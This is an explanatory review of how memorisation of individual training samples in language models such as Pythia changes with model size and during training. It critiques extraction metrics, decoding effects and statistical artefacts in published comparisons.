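# How the Memorisation of Individual Training Samples Changes with Model Size and During Training

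## When a training sample counts as memorised

In machine learning, a model has memorised an item of its training data if it can reproduce that item. A language model trained on billions of web pages can reproduce some passages word for word, such as software licences, Bible verses and occasionally text that occurred only a few times, but it cannot reproduce most of its training text. Even when the training text is the same, the items a model can reproduce vary with its size and change during training. The usual practical reasons for studying memorisation are privacy and copyright. Researchers also study it to understand how memorised items interact with any general rules the model has learned, since the same parameters store both.

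A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 70M model has 70 million and a 12B model has 12 billion. At each training step, the training program measures how badly the model predicted each next token in a batch of text, then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Greedy decoding is a rule for generating text that repeatedly appends the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same output.

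### Models with a public training record

To follow a single sample through training, a researcher needs the training data, its order, and many checkpoints. Commercial developers rarely publish any of these. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models built for this purpose. Eight models, from 70M to 12B parameters, trained in the same order on the Pile, a public collection of English text. A second set of eight trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and training ran for 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. They also published a tool for viewing the contents of any batch. A researcher can therefore pick one sequence,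 look up the step that used it, and test every model size on it at every checkpoint.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers much the same at a larger scale. In *OLMo* (2024), Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues trained models of 1B and 7B parameters on at least two trillion tokens and released the data, hundreds of checkpoints and enough information to reconstruct each batch. The next generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), reaches 32B parameters and has thousands of checkpoints. Pythia is old and small by current standards, but researchers still use it alongside the newer families: *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares checkpoints from Pythia, LLM360, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Most work on individual memorised samples still uses Pythia, partly because there is a public list of its memorised sequences.

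*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8B Pythia model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) leave out the 160M model, whose list of memorised sequences looks unlike those of the models closest to it in size. They could not tell whether the cause was a bug or a real effect. An odd bend at either size in a curve over the eight Pythia sizes is therefore somewhat suspect.

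### Exact matches and partial scores

The standard test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is "extractable with k tokens of context" if the model, using greedy decoding, produces it when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it somewhere in the training data. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with exactly those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

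Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), set k to 32 for Pythia. They prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as 32-extractable if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They used only the first 64 tokens of each sequence to limit computation, because they wanted to test seven checkpoints and running the whole training set through a model once takes about a third of the computation needed to train it.

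They also defined a memorisation score that gives partial credit. It compares the model's output with the true continuation position by position and takes the share of positions that agree:

score = (number of positions where output and true continuation have the same token) ÷ 32

A score of 1 is equivalent to 32-extractability. In one of the paper's invented examples, which uses ten tokens instead of 32, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7. A weakness of the score is that it gives no credit for matching text in a different position. In another example, the true text is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the output is "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Both contain "on trial for tax", but the phrase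 starts one token later in the output, so only the first three tokens match and the score is 0.3.

A score based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, avoids that penalty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, collect all the n-grams of the true continuation and ask what share of them appear anywhere in the output:

n-gram score = (n-grams of the true continuation that also occur in the output) ÷ (n-grams of the true continuation)

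They count a sample as memorised when its n-gram score exceeds 0.5, and use n = 2 unless they say otherwise. The Billy Bob output contains five of the nine true two-token runs, so it scores 0.56. It therefore counts as memorised, although its position-by-position score is 0.3 and it fails the exact test. At n = 1, however, the n-gram score ignores word order, so a scrambled copy of the text would score 1.

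The choice of n affects how much of a continuation counts as reproduced. Suppose the true continuation is 32 tokens long with no repeated tokens, and the model gets the first 20 right and then produces 12 tokens that occur nowhere in the true text. The true continuation contains 33 − n runs of length n, and the model has reproduced 21 − n of them, as long as n is at most 20.

| n | Runs in the true text | Runs reproduced | Score | Memorised at the 0.5 threshold? | Correct opening tokens needed to pass |
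|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | yes | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 19 | 0.61 | yes | 17 |
| 5 | 28 | 16 | 0.57 | yes | 19 |
| 10 | 23 | 11 | 0.48 | no | 21 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 32 |

Every row has the same model, sample and output, but the sample stops counting as memorised between n = 5 and n = 10. It first fails at n = 9, where the score of 12/24 just fails to exceed the threshold. The last column matters when comparing studies. If a larger model extends the correct opening from 15 tokens to 20, the sample becomes newly memorised under n = 2 but stays unmemorised under the exact rule. Two groups using different rules could therefore compare the same pair of models and correctly report quite different lists of gained samples.

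### Why exact matching turns small changes into large ones

The exact rule asks for 32 successes in a row. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token comes out right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a complete match is then p multiplied by itself 32 times:

- p = 0.97 gives 0.97³² ≈ 0.38
- p = 0.99 gives 0.99³² ≈ 0.73
- p = 0.999 gives 0.999³² ≈ 0.97

A gain of two percentage points per token, from 0.97 to 0.99, nearly doubles the number of samples that pass, and an equal decline nearly halves it. A graph of extractable samples against model size or training time can therefore jump even when the model's predictions improve smoothly.

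Greedy decoding involves no chance, so p is best read as a success rate over many similar samples. Some evidence supports the multiplication. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on question-and-answer data and counted how many consecutive words it got right after a prompt. The lengths of these runs were close to a geometric distribution, as a roughly constant chance of success per word would produce. Independence surely doesn't hold exactly, because real text has hard spots (a name, a date, the start of a new clause) with long easy stretches between them. Whether a sample counts as memorised may therefore depend on two or three tokens.

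The lag appears in Pythia. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked samples that are 32-extractable at the end of training. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the 1B model already ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of their continuation positions, but many of them became exactly extractable only later. The exact rule counts a sample as memorised only once the model gets the last remaining token right.

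### How far to trust one verdict

Eichin and colleagues also repeated the test on sequences from the public list for each Pythia model, and found that around 10 to 20% were not extractable. Only a small fraction of tokens disagreed, so they suspect small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those of the original study. If two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding difference can swap their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and everything after it follows from a different text. By the arithmetic above, a 0.3 to 0.7% chance of flipping per token would break 10 to 20% of 32-token matches. The percentage is rough because the team studied only 32 sequences in each group, and their explanation is plausible but untested. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) mentions a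 known issue with the 16-bit number format used in Pythia's training, and runs all the models in 32-bit format for that reason.

This affects more than one paper, because Prashanth and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues draw their memorised samples from the same public list. Errors of this kind should have little effect on statements about large groups of samples, but a claim that one particular sequence was lost between two models needs a fresh test of both models on the same machine.

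Whether a sample counts as memorised also depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6B model completed 33% of their test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, correctly gave the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding when prompted with "3.14159". A search that tracked several candidate continuations gave 500 digits, and greedy decoding gave 824 when the prompt also included the value of e. Failing to extract a text with a 32-token prompt is therefore weak evidence that the text has left no trace in the parameters.

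Greedy decoding also adds an arbitrary element. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a training text for which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and diverged from the text, so the text counts as not extractable. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining correct token first. When each token was sampled from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole text.

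Hayes and colleagues propose reporting q, the probability that the model produces the text in one attempt, instead of a yes or no. Computing q takes a single pass through the model, because q is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. The probability of seeing the text at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.162, this probability is over 50% with four attempts and over 90% with 14. Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability at least p.

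This measure gives much higher extraction rates. Of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with an unlimited number of attempts could extract 9.04%. For the 12B model the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. To check whether enough attempts would produce any text at all, the experimenters also tested emails from a different collection that was not in the training data. Even at the most lenient settings, the 2.8B model produced fewer than 1% of these, compared with more than 5% of the training emails.

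In one of their comparisons, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same corpus, but a lower rate under probabilistic extraction for every number of attempts. The choice of decoding rule can therefore also change which of two models counts as having memorised a given sample, and so which samples are listed as gained or lost. A probability would show a slow decline where greedy decoding shows a sudden loss. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to count extracted texts must still decide how high a probability is high enough.

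### Completing a text without having trained on it

All of these tests give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it can supply the rest. A model has learned the text if it can do this because the text was in its training data. But a model can also complete a predictable text it has never seen, just as a person can continue "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3" without having read the book.

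In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model can complete text exactly without having trained on an exact copy. They trained models of up to 2.8B parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then collected every document opening where the model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6B model did this for 151,598 openings. When they deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, it still completed 40% of them.

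Most of that 40% came from near-copies. The team searched the data for near-duplicates of a random sample of the sequences the model still completed, and found them for every one. These differed by a few characters or words, so the filter had missed them. When the team deleted every passage that shared a run of 20 tokens with a listed sequence, the new model completed 8% of the list. The figure was 2.6% with runs of ten tokens and 1.1% with runs of five. Most of the sequences it could still complete after the stricter filters followed a pattern, such as Roman numerals in order or a list of film posters that moved from the 1910s to the 1920s. The team found no case of what they call creative generalisation, a completion with neither a close match in the data nor a recognisable pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy experiment with OLMo-2-1B and 1,000 removed sequences,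 and the new model again completes a significant fraction of them.

In an older control, Carlini and colleagues gave passages from the Pile to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the Pile. GPT-2's successes were mainly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did not produce more of them. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore depended on its training data. This fits with the retraining result because GPT-2's training data lacked many of the near-copies as well as the originals, while the retrained models' data still contained the near-copies.

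Confusing general competence with memorisation matters most for rare samples, because a model that reproduces a text after a single exposure seems to show the most striking kind of memory. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a manual check of low-frequency sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced exactly. It identifies four patterns that can make a sequence falsely appear to have been memorised from one exposure. In one pattern, the sequence is a variant of other texts with different spacing or punctuation. The model recalls some tokens in such a sequence from memory and fills in others through general competence. Prashanth and colleagues accept that a model may reproduce a sequence it never trained on. They call these pattern-driven cases reconstruction, and distinguish them from recitation of often duplicated text and recollection of rare text.

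Liu and colleagues call a sample "extractable", rather than just "completed", only if it was in the training data. Even then, the model might have completed it from near-copies without ever training on the sample itself. Testing this requires comparing models trained with and without the sample, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorisation, but this is very expensive for large language models.

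### Separate runs and two kinds of forgetting

The retraining experiment also shows how much memorisation varies between runs of the same model, which matters for any comparison between models. Two training runs on the same data differ in their random starting parameters, the order of the data and small hardware effects. A number called the seed fixes the first two. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6B model five times on the data without exact copies. Each run could complete between 60,035 and 66,077 of the removed sequences, but which sequences it completed varied much more than how many. The second run completed 49,606 (82%) of the 60,742 sequences that the first run completed, and all five runs completed 34,185 of them (56%).

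So roughly one in five completions disappeared, and others took their place, with no change in model size or data. This figure does not apply directly to ordinary memorised samples, because exact copies of these sequences were no longer in the training data. Many were therefore probably borderline cases, and text that occurs hundreds of times in the data should be memorised more consistently. Still, not every difference between two models can be attributed to scale.

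There is less evidence of this kind for Pythia itself. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest models, from 14M to 410M parameters, with nine new seeds each. Average accuracy on standard tasks was consistent across seeds, apart from two unstable runs of the 410M model. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They did not measure memorisation, and the public list of 64-token samples cannot be used directly to test their models for it, because the documents were split into sequences at different places for each seed, so these models did not train on the same samples. Above 410M there is only one run per size, and those runs alone cannot show how much of the difference between, say, the 1B and 1.4B lists is due to chance.

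The literature uses "forgetting" both for a model losing the ability to complete a sample during training and for a larger model failing to complete a sample that a smaller one can. For example, if the 410M Pythia model can complete a sample and the 12B model cannot, the larger model is commonly said to have "forgotten" it, even though it started from its own random parameters and may never have been able to complete the sample. Forgetting across sizes is a difference between the lists of samples that the two models can complete. Its possible causes include a real effect of size, a different seed, and a near-tie between two tokens.

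Forgetting over training happens within one model, which might complete a sample at step 60,000 but not at step 80,000. Only further training has changed the parameters between those steps, so differences between seeds cannot explain the loss, although rounding and the all-or-nothing rule still can. The model has lost the ability to complete the sample, at least under that prompt and decoding rule, so it makes sense to ask which updates removed that ability and whether a later checkpoint recovers it.

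Pythia's published data order also lets researchers check whether a checkpoint had reached a given sequence in training. If a checkpoint from step 20,000 fails to reproduce a sequence that enters training at step 90,000, the failure is not forgetting, because the model has not yet trained on that sequence. If the checkpoint succeeds, it must have drawn on an earlier copy, a near-copy or a pattern.

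## Samples gained and lost between model sizes

When two models of different sizes are trained on the same data, a sample may be memorised by both models, only the smaller, only the larger, or neither. Samples that only the smaller model memorised count as lost between the two sizes, and samples that only the larger model memorised count as gained. "Lost" means only that the larger model did not memorise the sample.

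A graph of the number of memorised samples against model size shows only the gains minus the losses. If the number rises by 100, the larger model might have memorised every sample the smaller one did plus 100 more, or it might have memorised 1,100 new samples but not 1,000 of those the smaller one did. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two models sample by sample.

### Every Pythia size against the largest

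Biderman and colleagues made this comparison on Pythia's roughly 146 million training sequences, using the exact 32-token test. They treated each smaller model as a predictor of the 12B model: if the smaller model memorised a sequence, the prediction is that the 12B model will too. Two standard measures describe how well such predictions work. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised. In terms of the four sets:

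precision = both ÷ (both + small-only)

recall = both ÷ (both + large-only)

The second and third columns below are the published values. The other columns convert them into counts per 1,000 sequences that the 12B model memorised.

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Memorised by the smaller model | Memorised by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 206 | 197 | 9 | 803 |
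| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 305 | 289 | 16 | 711 |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 427 | 401 | 26 | 599 |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 550 | 512 | 38 | 488 |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 598 | 554 | 44 | 446 |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 724 | 658 | 66 | 342 |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 899 | 795 | 104 | 205 |

For example, the 70M model memorised 197 of every 1,000 sequences that the 12B model memorised. Those 197 make up 95.6% of the sequences the 70M model memorised, so its total is 197 ÷ 0.956 ≈ 206. Going from the 70M model to the 12B model therefore loses about nine memorised sequences and gains 803.

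Gains outnumber losses at every size, but by very different margins. From 70M to 12B, almost all the changes are gains. From 6.9B to 12B, about 104 sequences are lost and 205 gained for every 1,000 that the 12B model memorised, so a net rise of about 100 results from 309 changes. The 12B model memorised 1.62% of all sequences, or about 2.4 million, so it lacks roughly 250,000 sequences that the 6.9B model memorised.

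Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test that requires twice as many matching tokens. For every 1,000 sequences the 12B model memorised under this test, there were about 8 that the 70M model had memorised and the 12B model had not. For the 6.9B model, the figure was about 114. In the second set of Pythia models, which trained on deduplicated data, the figures were 11 and 99. The pattern therefore depends little on how many matching tokens the test requires or on near-duplicates in the data.

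In the table, the 12B model failed to memorise 4.4% of the sequences that the 70M model memorised, but 11.6% of those that the 6.9B model memorised, although the 6.9B model is much closer to it in size. This is probably because the 70M model memorised only text that almost any model memorises, while the 6.9B model also memorised many borderline sequences. Small differences between training runs, or a near-tie between two tokens at testing, could put a borderline sequence on one model's list and not the other's. If losses came mainly from large models learning differently from small ones, the 70M model should show the highest loss rate.

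### Why small models predict memorisation well and its absence badly

The 12B model memorised 1.62% of the data, so a random list of sequences would have a precision of 0.0162. The 70M model's precision is 59 times higher. Evidently, much of what makes a sequence easy to memorise is in the text itself and how often it occurs, which don't change with model size.

Compressibility is another such property. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia models on a million examples of recent web text that contained no duplicated sequences. The examples that both a 1.4B and a 12B model memorised compressed into far fewer bytes than 25,000 other examples from the same data, and the 1.4B model assigned them much higher probability. Easily compressed text has fewer independent details to store, so a small model can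 memorise it and a large model usually does too.

Recall is low almost entirely because the 70M model memorised fewer sequences than the 12B model, rather than different ones. The 70M model memorised only 206 sequences for every 1,000 that the 12B model did, so its recall could not exceed 0.206 even if the 12B model had memorised all of those 206. Its actual recall was 0.197.

The same arithmetic explains why the correlation between two models' lists of memorised samples falls sharply as the gap in model size widens, as Biderman and colleagues report. For rare yes-or-no events, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, which gives about 0.84 for 6.9B against 12B and 0.43 for 70M against 12B. But even a list of 206 samples that lay entirely inside a list of 1,000 would have a correlation of only 0.45 with it, so the low correlation is not evidence that small and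 large models tend to memorise different text.

The 12B model gains 205 sequences over the 6.9B model. Of these, 104 offset an equal number of losses, and the other 101 account for the 12B model's longer list. Of the 803 sequences it gains over the 70M model, only nine offset losses.

A developer who wants to know in advance whether a large model will memorise certain records learns more when a small model memorises them than when it does not. Before the developer tests any smaller model, a typical sequence has a 1.62% chance of being one that the 12B model memorises. If the 70M model memorised it, the chance rises to 95.6%. If the 70M model did not, the chance falls only to 1.3%. Even if the 6.9B model did not memorise it, the chance is still 0.34%, and training that model takes about 57% as much computation as training the 12B model. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using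 small models to show that a larger one will not memorise something.

### "Emergent" memorisation

Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorisation" for memorisation in large models that nobody could have predicted from what smaller models memorise. The term comes from research on abilities that seem to appear abruptly once a model is large enough. They call their own evidence "emergent" or "semi-emergent", and say the comparison with abilities is not exact.

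The 342 sequences per 1,000 that separate the 2.8B and 12B models fit this description if the only information about the 2.8B model is its list of memorised sequences. But that list leaves out near misses. If the 2.8B model got 31 of the 32 tokens right on most of these sequences, the apparent jump would come from the all-or-nothing rule, and a finer measurement of the 2.8B model might predict these sequences well.

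Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, sorted sequences into five bands by memorisation score, each 0.2 wide, and tracked them across the deduplicated Pythia models from 410M to 2.8B and from 2.8B to 12B. Most sequences stayed in the same band, and those in the highest band were the most stable, with over 90% remaining there. This agrees with the exact test, under which the 12B model kept 91% of the sequences the 2.8B model had memorised. Chen and colleagues also found fewer sequences with scores near zero in larger models, so as models grow, they can reproduce part of some sequences before they can reproduce all of them.

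Sequences were more likely to stay in their band from 2.8B to 12B than from 410M to 2.8B, and Chen and colleagues conclude that memorisation becomes more fixed as models grow. However, the model becomes only 4.3 times as large in the second step, compared with nearly seven times in the first, and a smaller increase should produce fewer changes anyway. Separating the two explanations would require comparing steps that increase model size by the same factor.

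A few sequences fell from the highest band to a low one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models memorise some sequences by chance rather than because of any particular feature of the text. That is plausible, but a large fall in score need not mean a large difference in what the model has learned. A single mistake on the fifth token may lower the 12B model's score to about 4 ÷ 32 = 0.125, even if the model would have completed the rest correctly given the right token. A better test of emergence would use the probability that the smaller model gives each correct token, as probabilistic extraction does. Sequences that the larger model gains would count as emergent only if those probabilities could not be used to predict the gains.

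### Comparing each model with all the smaller ones

Zhang and colleagues compare each model with all smaller models. In the first version of their paper, they tested 1,000 sequences on the eight Pythia sizes and sorted the sequences into six categories, two of which describe changes with model size. A sample is "newly memorised" at a given size if the model of that size memorised it and no smaller model did. It is "newly forgotten" if the model of that size did not memorise it but at least one smaller model did.

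These categories differ from pairwise gains and losses. The table below follows an invented sample that four of the eight models memorised.

| Model | Memorised? | Compared with the next smaller model | Compared with all smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | no | – | – |
| 160M | no | no change | – |
| 410M | yes | gained | newly memorised |
| 1B | no | lost | newly forgotten |
| 1.4B | yes | gained | – |
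| 2.8B | yes | no change | – |
| 6.9B | no | lost | newly forgotten |
| 12B | yes | gained | – |

The sample is gained three times but newly memorised only once, because at every size above 410M, some smaller model has memorised it. A sample can be newly forgotten up to seven times. If only the 70M model had memorised this sample, it would count as newly forgotten at every larger size, although only one pair of neighbouring models would differ in whether they memorised it.

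Zhang and colleagues report that models of neighbouring sizes share more than 70% of their memorised samples. As the models grow, the newly memorised rate falls from 31.7% to 5.7% when the score is based on two-token runs, and the newly forgotten rate rises from zero to 20% when it is based on ten-token runs. The number of memorised samples per parameter, which they use as a measure of efficiency, also falls with size. These results seem to show that larger models memorise less new text and forget more of what smaller models had memorised. Zhang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a change in inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a model to learn some patterns before others.

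### The same trends without any effect of size

The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers cited, illustrates what the cumulative categories would look like if model size had no effect. Suppose that eight models each memorise any given sample with probability 0.2, independently of one another. Each model then memorises 20% of the samples on average.

A sample is newly memorised by the k-th model if the k − 1 earlier models all missed it and the k-th did not. It is newly forgotten if at least one earlier model memorised it and the k-th missed it:

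newly memorised = 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.2

newly forgotten = (1 − 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) × 0.8

| Position of the model, k | Newly memorised | Newly forgotten | Lost from the previous model | Gained from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | – | – |
| 2 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 39.0% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 47.2% | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 53.8% | 16% | 16% |
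| 7 | 5.2% | 59.0% | 16% | 16% |
| 8 | 4.2% | 63.2% | 16% | 16% |

All percentages are shares of the whole set of samples. The eight models differ only by chance, yet the newly memorised share falls from 20% to about 4% and the newly forgotten share rises from zero to about 63%. The pairwise losses and gains stay at 16% throughout, as expected.

The cumulative trends arise because larger models are compared with more smaller models. Each additional smaller model may already have memorised a given sample, so fewer samples can count as new and more can count as forgotten. If Pythia had sixteen sizes, the newly forgotten share at the largest would be 77%. At the smallest size the share must be zero, because there is no smaller model to compare it with.

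The real 12B model memorised 95.6% of the 70M model's list, but it would have memorised only 1.62% if the models were independent. A more realistic version starts with 1,000 samples. All eight models memorise 150 of them, none memorises 750, and each model has a 50% chance of memorising each of the remaining 100. Every model still memorises 200 on average. The number of newly memorised samples falls from 200 at the first model to 25 at the second and less than one at the eighth. The number of newly forgotten samples rises from zero to 25 and then levels off at about 50, or 5% of the total. The same two trends therefore appear in a milder form, although size again has no effect.

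Falling newly memorised rates and rising newly forgotten rates are therefore poor evidence that larger models forget more. Size could still have a real effect in addition to the artefact. To detect it, Zhang and colleagues would have to show that the newly forgotten rate rises faster than it would among equally capable models with the same amount of random variation.

The pairwise counts of Biderman and colleagues give a rough range for the cumulative total. For every 1,000 sequences the 12B model memorised, there are 104 that the 6.9B model memorised and the 12B model did not, so at least 104 count as newly forgotten at 12B. The losses from all seven smaller models add up to 303, which is the maximum because some sequences may be counted more than once. The range is 9% to 23% of the sequences that at least one model memorised. The 20% that Zhang and colleagues found would fall within this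 range if they used the same denominator. They used a different matching rule, so the agreement could be accidental, but it shows that a cumulative rate of 20% does not require an unusual amount of forgetting.

### Unclear denominators and a small sample

Zhang and colleagues do not state the denominator of their percentages. It could plausibly be all 1,000 sequences, the sequences the given model memorised, or the sequences any model memorised. The choice affects even a simple overlap between two models. Under the exact test, the sequences that both the 6.9B and 12B Pythia models memorised make up 88% of the smaller list, 80% of the larger list and 72% of the two lists combined.

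The newly memorised rates, which run from 31.7% down to 5.7%, seem most likely to be shares of the sequences memorised by at least one model, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The eight rates would then have to add up to 100% and average 12.5%, which is possible with values in this range. The 31.7% can hardly be a share of all the sequences, because that model would then have memorised at least 31.7% of them in total, and the paper gives overall memorisation rates of only 19 to 22%, even when matching single tokens.

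The overlaps are also hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues give an overlap of 43% for the 160M and 410M Pythia models, which are adjacent in size. This is well below the figure of more than 70% for adjacent sizes. The two figures might use different denominators, or the 160M model might be unusual, since its public list of memorised sequences also looked different from those of the models closest to it in size.

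How the 1,000 sequences were chosen also matters. In a random sample of that size from the Pile, the 12B model would have memorised about 16 sequences exactly, and fewer than two would have been lost between 6.9B and 12B, too few to show a trend in losses. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their sequences from the public list of memorised ones. But if that list belongs to one model, the sample contains nothing that model failed to memorise, so it cannot show that model's losses. A model tested on its own list should also pass the memorisation test on most of the sequences, not on a fifth of them, so it remains unclear what population the sample represents.

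Random error adds to the uncertainty. If 5.7% is a share of 1,000 sequences, it represents 57 of them, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. If it is a share of 200 memorised sequences, it represents about 11, and the 95% interval is roughly 3% to 10%. The ten-token rule is stricter, so its rates may be based on even fewer samples. With 50 memorised samples, a newly forgotten rate of 20% would represent ten samples, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Measuring how the rate changes between model sizes would require far more data.

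### Memorised samples per parameter

The efficiency measure, the number of memorised samples per parameter, falls as model size increases in every dataset with suitable figures. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation roughly tripled from 70M to 12B parameters, while the parameter count grew 171-fold, so the ratio fell by a factor of about 57. In Biderman and colleagues' counts, memorisation grew about fivefold and the ratio fell by a factor of 35.

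The ratio of memorised samples to parameters falls whenever memorisation grows more slowly than the parameter count, even if no sample is ever lost, so a falling ratio does not show that larger models forget more. It would also be strange to expect a constant ratio. The 70M model memorised about 0.33% of its training sequences, so the 12B model would have had to memorise 57% of the Pile to keep the ratio the same.

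Chen and colleagues found that the total number of fully memorised sequences rose much more from 70M to 2.8B parameters than from 2.8B to 12B, and took this as a sign that models have a limited capacity for memorisation. But the first step multiplies the number of parameters by 40, and the second by only 4.3. If the counts above are scaled so that the 12B model has 1,000, they rise by about 97 per doubling in size in the first step and 131 in the second. For the deduplicated models, the rises are 96 and 124. Once the size of the step is taken into account, there is no sign that memorisation levels off within the Pythia family.

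Liu and colleagues provide a check outside Pythia. Their original models exactly completed 76,648 document openings at 304M parameters, 116,270 at 774M, 151,598 at 1.6B and 175,813 at 2.8B. Each doubling in size added roughly 30,000 completions, while the number per million parameters fell from 252 to 63. Both trends describe the same totals, which do not identify the samples that were lost between sizes.

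### Separating size from chance

The Pythia comparisons above use one training run per size, so they cannot show whether a difference is due to model size or chance. Biderman and colleagues considered repeated runs too expensive when they built the models, estimating that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computation.

Borkar and colleagues come closest to a comparison with repeated runs. They studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, but they also fine-tuned ordinary Pythia models for comparison. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The 1.4B model memorised 96% of the examples that the 1B model did. Of the million examples, the 1.4B model memorised about 1,700 and the 12B model about 3,330. They had 1,372 in common, or about 80% of those the 1.4B model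 memorised, so about 330 were lost and 1,955 gained from the 1.4B model to the 12B.

Borkar and colleagues trained the 1.4B model three times, found a core of examples that it memorised every time, and concluded that memorisation is largely deterministic. The conclusion is reasonable for the core, but the way they combined the runs makes the losses hard to interpret. Their list for the 1.4B model contains every example that any of the three runs memorised, while the 12B list appears to come from a single run. An example that one 1.4B run memorised by luck therefore counts as lost if the 12B run missed it, which exaggerates the losses. If they also used the combined list in the comparison with the 1B model, the losses there are understated, because an example counts as kept if any of the three 1.4B runs memorised it. This may partly explain the gap between 96% and 80%, along with the larger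 jump in size.

All three runs also started from the published 1.4B model, so they probably differ less than three models trained from scratch would. Fine-tuning for several passes over a million examples is a different process from training for a single long pass over the Pile.

In an early experiment in the same paper, Borkar and colleagues instead used models from Pythia's original training. They tested the 2.8B and 12B models at step 116,000 on the roughly one million sequences from the preceding 1,000 steps. The 2.8B model had memorised 2,785 of them, and the 12B model had memorised 2,117 of those, or 76%. Biderman and colleagues found 91% for the same two sizes at the end of training. The 2.8B model memorised 0.27% of the sequences here, whereas the precision and recall figures imply about 1.2%. The 12B rates agree closely (1.57% here), so the discrepancy lies with the smaller model.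 The 2.8B checkpoints may not match the published data order, so this model may not have just trained on these sequences. Until someone checks this, the 76% is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same data and found no memorised example in common between any two families, although models within a family overlapped heavily. They attribute this to differences in how the families process text, but the result is too extreme for that explanation. The larger OLMo-2 model memorised 8.9% of the million examples and the larger Qwen-3 model 3.45%. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 3,000 examples, and the paper also shows that all three families favour easily compressed text, which should raise the number further. The absence of any overlap suggests that the examples did not cover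 the same text in each family. The families split text into tokens differently, so a 50-token prompt and its continuation cover different stretches of the same document.

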